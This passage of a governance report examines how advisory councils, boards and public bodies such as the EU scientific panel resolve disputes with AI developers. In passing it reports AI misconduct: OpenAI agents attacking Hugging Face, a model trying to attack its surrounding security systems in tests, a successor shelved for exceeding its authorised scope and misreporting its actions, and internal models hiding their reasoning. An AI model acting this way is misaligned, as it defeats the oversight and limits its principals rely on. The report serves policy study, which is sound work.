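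Kennedy called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He was not reacting to a particular vote. Siri, a lawyer who supports the removals, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the former members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety. Industry influence would be a good reason to remove a member, but it is a charge against individuals, and Kennedy dismissed everyone at once. He then chose replacements in about two days without the usual vetting, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, in which the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist (2026) welcomed the later ruling against him.

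The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on Covid-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, this time without a committee vote. When the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, the government argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that Kennedy could change the schedule without it.

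On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled against the government on three grounds. The CDC had to consult the committee before changing the schedule, the new membership was not fairly balanced as the law requires, and the government had not properly explained why it abandoned its usual process. By his count, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and the January changes, and suspended the committee's votes, but did not reinstate the 17 former members.

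The government appealed only the ruling on the 13 appointees. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 6 October the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The appeal was still pending in mid-November. Even if the government wins, the earlier votes and the changes to the childhood schedule will stay blocked.

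The committee has not met since the ruling. Jaxen (2026) reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that it has cancelled three meetings and that the next is due in late February 2027. The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October. The government's lawyer blamed the delay on fear that the court would block any new members too, but Siri says the health department could have appointed a new committee at any time.

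The delay is costing patients money. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over, but insurers need not cover it because the committee has not recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who had to pay $40 for the vaccine. A recommendation in January 2027 might not bind many insurers until 2029, because the duty to cover a vaccine takes effect slowly. The lawsuit undid decisions that Kennedy had made without a lawful committee but did not create a committee that could make new ones.

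### A council that never met

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting.

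The dispute was about who should sit on Google's council, which had given no advice, though people often cite the case as a company silencing its critics. Schuett and colleagues suggest a company should usually leave the first appointments to a special committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did for its Oversight Board.

### The Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The following year the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition in the cameras. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company what safeguards a pilot would need and began writing a public report.

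On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to develop Taser drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board about this. After strong public criticism, the chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June. Nine members resigned publicly the next day. (Schuett and colleagues count eleven members in all, although twelve had voted.)

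The resignations came after the pause, so they cannot have caused it. But Smith already knew that members were leaving, since he expressed regret about it when he announced the pause, so the threat of resignations may have helped. No other council discussed here came closer to stopping the decision it opposed, although this one won only a pause and lost most of its members. Later that year Axon announced a new council, which Schuett and colleagues describe as giving feedback on a limited number of products.

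### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board of directors, unlike an advisory council, controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest.

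The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, leaving only one of the four directors who had removed Altman.

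A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner gave a much fuller account of her reasons that May, including that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but this was six months after the removal and too late to win over the staff.

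The following month, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to secure effective oversight, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The crisis partly supports their view. The directors had more power than any council is likely to get, but the staff and the main investor could make the company worthless by leaving. Directors with a specific, published complaint might not have lost so quickly.

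### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. None was a council member, but a company's council relies on employees like them to learn what the official test report leaves out. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

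Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Both had argued inside the company against designs that would make it harder for people to monitor a model's reasoning. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She also said that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

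OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. In a statement to NPR, carried by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its policies more than once. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. The three deny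 sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its designs, but it could also use a leak inquiry to get rid of critics.

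On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's directors and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI published a reply from its research leaders, who agreed with the recommendations and stood by the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of the month 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

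The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Access to staff is still limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a worried employee is unlikely to use a channel that alerts her employer.

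### Which protections would have helped?

Five protections come up repeatedly in these disputes. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would have changed the outcome. In Nutt's case, the outcome is his dismissal, because none of the five protections would have moved cannabis back to class C.

| Case | Fixed terms | Removal only for cause | Separate funding | Right to publish | Outside appointment |
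|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutt | No | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Vaccine committee | No | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| Google's council | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Axon's board | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| OpenAI's researchers, 2026 | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |

*Fixed terms* did little to protect the drugs and vaccine advisers, because ministers ended those terms early. The advisers also needed *removal for cause*, a rule that allows dismissal only for a specified reason such as misconduct. Schuett and colleagues would also require a special majority to remove a member, and would forbid removal over the substance of a member's decisions. Under such a rule Kennedy would have needed a case against each of the 17 advisers, though he might have had one against some of them.

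If a rule allows dismissal only for cause, someone other than the decision-maker has to judge whether there is cause. If Johnson had been the judge, he could have called Nutt's lecture misconduct. OpenAI says it did have cause, so the rule would have helped there only if it also required written reasons and a hearing outside management. The three might still have lost their jobs, but their colleagues would have known what the company thought they had done wrong.

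A *right to publish* would have removed Johnson's main complaint against Nutt. At Axon, a report on the smaller pilot might have made the company more cautious about announcing the larger plan. OpenAI's directors could already explain themselves publicly and mostly chose not to. In an AI company the right needs limits, since no member should publish a model's design. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes sensible limits from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

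Outside appointment of members would have mattered most for the vaccine committee. If scientific bodies had chosen the replacements, Kennedy would have gained much less by removing the original members. Outside appointment might also have given Google a less divisive council, though employees can object to an outsider's choices too.

The "no" in every row for *separate funding* is weak evidence against it, because these are famous cases in which somebody openly dismissed or defied a council. Cases where a company quietly cuts its council's budget, or where council members keep silent to protect their fees, do not make the news. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, which is probably not enough to buy anyone's silence, though a six-figure salary might be.

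None of the five would have made Axon ask its board about drones in schools, or made the CDC ask its committee about the January changes. The CDC's changes failed in court because the law required consultation. Few companies are under a similar duty, so the rule itself would have to require a written opinion from the council, favourable or not, before a release.

The rule also has to cover an empty council. US law requires an advisory board's approval to remove the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. President Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members, which left nobody who could approve a removal, and officials then tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, anyway. In November 2026 an appeals court held that the attempt was unlawful, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*. Abramowitz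 kept his post, but the government had already put him and about 1,300 other employees on indefinite leave.

If a company copied this rule, a chief executive who removed the six objectors still could not release her model. But the rule would also delay useful products while the seats are empty, as the vaccine committee shows. An outside body should therefore fill any vacancy within a few weeks, and the chief executive should have no say in whom it picks.

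## Who settles disagreements inside AI companies

The nine-member council in the example is more independent than most of the people who review real AI models. The large developers ask people to assess a model before release, but the assessors are mostly employees, and the companies have published little about what happens when an assessor objects.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
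|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A group of senior staff | The chief executive or his delegate | Directors of the non-profit that controls the company |
| Anthropic | Safety staff and outside reviewers | The chief executive and the officer in charge of safety policy | The board of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Management, with the councils approving safety plans | Google's senior management, presumably |
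| Microsoft | Internal reviewers | Executive officers or their delegates | The chief executive or the board, presumably |

### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its main rules on releases. They cover three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping make biological or chemical weapons, mounting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the *High* level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model at the *Critical* level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

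A release then goes through three stages.

1. *Advice.* The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It judges how much risk remains and, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it, recommends to the company's leadership "whether it's safe enough to deploy".

2. *Decision.* The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.

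3. *Oversight.* The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The board can reverse what the leadership decided.

If OpenAI's advisory group opposes a release and the chief executive wants it, he can go ahead. No published rule sends the dispute to the directors automatically (a trigger), holds the model back while they consider it (a standstill) or sets a deadline for their decision. The committee is a higher authority and may step in, but someone has to tell it in time, and if it does nothing the chief executive's decision stands.

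The advisers are also in a weak position. The leadership appoints them for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. When the framework came out, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the document did not name the group's members. A member who thinks the chief executive is making a serious mistake would therefore have to oppose the person who controls her seat, and nobody outside the company would know she had done so.

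### Can the committee stop a release or only delay it?

In September 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at the same time, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. The power had no time limit, so the committee could presumably have delayed a model forever, but a chief executive could have argued that "delay" meant the model must eventually be released.

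OpenAI removed most of that doubt in October 2025, when it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California to get approval for a new corporate structure. Those commitments let the committee require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the for-profit company. On paper, the committee's veto is about as strong as that of any body discussed here.

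In an interview that November, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its veto, citing confidentiality. Directors hold the veto, so it helps the advisers only if the directors agree with them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the EU, gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. This second framework also sets a much lower bar for serious risk, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Irish directors and the committee could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and the framework has no procedure for resolving such a disagreement. It requires OpenAI to show both bodies any material change to the rules "for oversight", which seems to mean less than approval.

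### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best case for tracing OpenAI's procedure, because it was the company's first model at the Critical level and came soon after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack. Even so, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept some larger training runs paused for longer. It restarted one of the largest on 28 August.

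On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level, and two days later it released Astra with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work.

Someone inside the company could reasonably have objected to this. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI has also said that, out of caution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that reasoning, development should have stopped by 7 August unless the new standard already existed. OpenAI could answer that it had set the standard by then, or that the rule did not apply to a model whose level was still under investigation.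 Its account does not date the standard, so outsiders cannot settle the point. *Path to Astra* does not reveal who at OpenAI settled it, though someone must have.

The evidence for the release left room for disagreement too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave the models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements. But OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and whether a refusal rate of 91.5% contributes enough to that is exactly the kind of question on which nine informed people might split 6 to 3. (The company had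 other layers of protection, so the remaining 8.5% would not all have succeeded.)

As far as OpenAI has made public, the breach mainly changed its safeguards and personnel. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. This need not mean less safety work, but it could leave the advisory group without one dedicated team to report problems to it.

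The committee, on the other hand, gained a member who is unlikely to be complacent. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government, joined the Foundation's board in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment partly answers the worry that directors know too little to judge a technical dispute, but it doesn't give anyone the right to bring a dispute to him.

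### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

Later that September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off in which a model that is careful about its limits may give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

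OpenAI has not said who made this decision. The advisory group may have recommended against release, and the chief executive may have agreed. He may have dropped the model before the group finished its work, or the committee may have stopped him. Customers would see the same result in each case, but only the last would show that the directors' veto works. If everyone agreed, the case shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons, but not who prevails in a dispute.

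Naming the body would have cost OpenAI very little, since it had already explained what was wrong with the model.

### OpenAI's outside advisers

OpenAI also has several councils with outside members, and the Mission Advisory Council is the most obscure. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published in October 2026, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed the council along with the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" but did not explain what the council does. OpenAI does not seem to have published the council's membership rules or powers. Until it does, there is no good reason to count the council as a check on releases.

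The others have narrower subjects. According to Techzine, the Frontier Risk Council consists of cybersecurity specialists who help OpenAI's technical teams assess risks, and the company planned to extend the council's work to other dangers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* introduced a group of independent advisers on how to check and announce mathematical results. OpenAI set up the group after an unreleased model solved more than 100 long-standing problems, faster than the company's mathematicians expected.

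In October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of researchers on mental health who would advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). On the same day, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI had informally consulted many of the council's members earlier that year, for example on parental controls, but the timing does not suggest that it waited for the council's opinion on allowing erotica.

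According to press reports, the members opposed the feature unanimously at a meeting in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI told them it intended to go ahead. In March it postponed the launch, and later that month shelved the feature indefinitely.

This is probably the closest real case to this report's running example. A standing council opposed a product, discussion did not settle the matter, and the company had no rule for what to do next. The council got what it wanted, but staff and investors had reportedly objected too, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time. The public learned of the vote only because somebody talked to reporters. If OpenAI had had an automatic duty to publish its reasons, it would have had to answer eight experts in January instead of letting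 the plan fade in March.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders power over the company's directors instead of its models. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so management cannot fill the Trust with friends. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

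The trustees do not decide on releases. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (an executive who oversees the policy) decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision, the test report and any internal or external feedback with the board and the Trust. The board also had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

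This rule ensured that the people above the chief executive would hear about a release before it happened, which OpenAI's published rules do not, but it guaranteed nothing more. If most trustees thought a release was reckless, they could tell the directors, who could overrule the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees could appoint different ones when seats came up, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. This gave the trustees great power over a period of years, but little ability to stop a launch planned for the following week.

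In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular public reports on risk and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. The company reasoned that stopping alone would help little if less careful competitors carried on. The change made disagreement harder to resolve, because an objector who could once point to a threshold and a promise to stop now has to persuade her superiors that the risk is too high overall, a judgement on which they can differ.

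Anthropic paused the general release of advanced models in late November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the accompanying delay to training. His announcement does not show whether he proposed it himself or the directors or trustees pressed him to, so the pause is no better a test of Anthropic's structure than GPT-6.1 Astra is of OpenAI's.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

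In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work within Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Korbak and his colleagues say Altman committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".

Access matters a lot because part-time advisers usually see what the company chooses to put in a file, while an evaluator who sits with the engineers can notice what is missing. But an employee with full access to the test results still can't stop a release, and neither company has said that an embedded evaluator can. An evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe can tell the managers and, within the limits of her contract, the public.

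OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research protects unfavourable findings from being cut, which makes Apollo much like a purely advisory council with a right to publish. The arrangement also depends on informal cooperation, which Korbak and colleagues warn has become riskier. They say OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for such work during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they asked it to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside organisations. Employees will tell an evaluator little if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

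### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on councils of its own executives and researchers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, if a model approaches a dangerous capability, bodies such as these two councils review and approve the response plan.

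Google's use of a separate testing team is worth copying. Developers test their own models, and this team also runs what Google calls assurance evaluations and reports the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The developers learn the broad findings but do not see the test questions, so they cannot train the model to pass. If the nine council members had evidence of this kind, it would be hard for the chief executive's staff to select it for them.

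The framework names no one to settle the dispute if a council refuses its approval and the chief executive insists. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little outsiders can learn about such decisions. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at a summit in Seoul. The safety document described no disagreement inside the councils, though there may have been none.

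### Microsoft and the test in India

Microsoft's framework for its most capable models leaves release decisions to its executive officers or people they appoint. The company has also had internal committees on responsible AI for years. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, who then led its research laboratories, said Microsoft had given up significant sales because of recommendations from one of them, Aether. He had helped set up the committee, so he was not a neutral source, though it is unusual to boast about an employer's lost sales.

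Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the use of OpenAI's most powerful models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. A former OpenAI employee said in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that GPT-4 was involved, then confirmed that some of the tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them in advance.

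The Deployment Safety Board had a formal veto but could not use it on a test that nobody had brought to it, and OpenAI's directors reportedly did not hear about the episode from management. Perhaps the people who ran the test thought it too small to count as a deployment. If so, this is the same loophole as calling a launch a preview, and a rule covering any use by members of the public would have closed it.

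### A panel to decide whether OpenAI has built AGI

The two companies have also arranged for outsiders to settle a dispute about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original contract, OpenAI's board alone could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then lose its rights to later technology. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, so it had good reason to dislike a rule that let OpenAI end the deal by declaring that it had reached AGI.

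In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a true referral, because neither party decides the dispute. By default, OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim, so a slow or divided panel would favour Microsoft. The companies did not publish who would choose the experts or what majority the panel would need.

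Less has depended on the panel since April 2026, when the companies revised the agreement so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves.

The clearest outside referral in any of these companies' arrangements was about money. Each of the two companies involved had a strong interest in stopping the other from deciding alone and had lawyers to protect that interest, but safety advisers have no such bargaining power.

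### Disputes about models that nobody has released

These procedures all deal mainly with releases, but some of the sharpest disagreements may now concern models that stay inside the company. In November 2026 Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could ever safely release some of their most advanced internal systems. According to Axios's unnamed sources, some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations of it. Some researchers also questioned whether the companies should train stronger models before better safety methods exist.

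OpenAI's rules partly cover models that have not been launched. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of any model at the High level in cybersecurity. It also requires a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI's newer governance framework applies to internal use only where a model might get around the company's oversight. A researcher who objects to a training run therefore has fewer written rules to cite than one who objects to a launch. She also has fewer allies, because customers, regulators and journalists may not know that the model exists.

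### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

The four companies are fairly typical of the industry, or somewhat better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which staff of the non-profit SaferAI completed in December 2025, graded the published safety policies of 12 developers. The graders used 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

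Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Subject | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
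| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Governance, which includes decision-making, advice, audit and board oversight, has by far the largest gap between the ceiling and the median. This is somewhat encouraging, because companies have long known how to appoint a risk officer or an auditor, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI. Between them, the 12 developers have also already promised most of what the graders wanted.

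The typical company has promised far less. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The graders also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

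These scores need some caution because the graders assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They admit that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included three of the graders, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. Several of the policies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have since changed.

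California law has made vague wording more attractive. The state can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised its advisers a hearing before the directors could be fined for skipping it, while a promise of "appropriate" review would be hard to break. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a frontier model, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the chief executive to promise as little as possible.

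## Who settles disagreements in public AI bodies

A council that doubts that its company's directors will give it a fair hearing might prefer to take a dispute to a public body. Governments have created several advisers and review procedures for frontier AI, but few can do much once a developer rejects their advice. At most laboratories today, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The European Union comes closest to a real referral.

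### Europe's three advisory bodies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set up three advisory bodies. The AI Board has one representative from each member country and helps them apply the Act consistently. The advisory forum includes companies, universities and campaign groups, and gives opinions when the Board or the European Commission asks. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

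None of them can give a developer orders. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that power belongs to the Commission, which acts through a department called the AI Office. But the scientific panel can make the AI Office take a decision by sending it a *qualified alert* under Article 90 of the Act. The panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's *systemic risk* category, which carries extra duties for developers. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.

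### How a qualified alert works

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

1. *Preparation.* Any member of the scientific panel can start preparing an alert at any time, without the Commission's permission. She will apparently do it unpaid, because the Commission pays only for work that the AI Office has requested.

2. *Evidence.* An expert whom the secretariat has put in charge of a task can ask for documents from the developer if a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, agree. The AI Office may refuse but must give reasons. It is unclear whether a member working on her own initiative can use this route.

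3. *Vote.* A majority of all the members, so 31 of the 60, must approve the alert.

4. *Decision.* The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk, and under the Act the Commission can go as far as asking for the model's withdrawal and fining a developer that refuses. If the AI Office decides to do none of this, it closes the alert.

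5. *Follow-up.* If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. Three members of the scientific panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

This gives the experts a trigger, a named recipient and a deadline, which is more than OpenAI's published rules give its Safety Advisory Group. However, the two weeks start only when the AI Office receives a complete alert, and if it asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until that information arrives. The regulation does not suspend use of the model in the meantime, so customers can keep using it, and there is no provision for what happens if the AI Office misses the deadline.

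The oddest gap is that the regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert or to report that decision to the AI Board. When the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must explain why and regularly report such decisions to the Board. Thirty-one experts could therefore warn of a serious risk without being told why the AI Office refused to act, and the member countries might never hear about the warning. The AI Office could reasonably want to keep an unproven suspicion about a company out of the newspapers, but that does not justify withholding an explanation from experts who have already signed a declaration of confidentiality.

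Outsiders may also find it hard to learn whether the scientific panel has ever issued an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and similar material, but the list of documents it must publish does not specifically mention alerts.

### Who runs the scientific panel?

The AI Office receives the alerts and also helps run the panel that sends them. It provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission chooses the panel's chair after hearing the experts' recommendation. It also appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms, so an expert who wants another term might hesitate to embarrass the AI Office.

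Some of the protections are good. Experts cannot work for an AI developer, and the regulation ties dismissal to specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality. However, the Commission and the AI Office judge whether those grounds exist. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to fill vacancies, which would have helped the American vaccine committee.

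Three members can ask the chair to seek a public hearing with outsiders. If the chief executive in the running example sold her model in Europe, the six objectors on her council might be able to present their concerns at such a hearing, as long as their contracts allowed it.

### When European governments disagree

The Act has a stronger procedure for disputes between member countries. Suppose the French authorities decide that an AI system for screening job applicants is dangerous and take it off the French market, but the Irish authorities disagree. Under Article 81 of the Act as adopted in 2024, Ireland has three months to object. The Commission then consults France and the company, and must decide within six months of France's notification whether the restriction is justified. If it is, the other countries must take similar action. If not, France must lift it. For practices that the Act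 bans outright, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide.

If neither a country nor the Commission objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified. The French restriction can also stay in force while the Commission considers the dispute, which makes caution the default.

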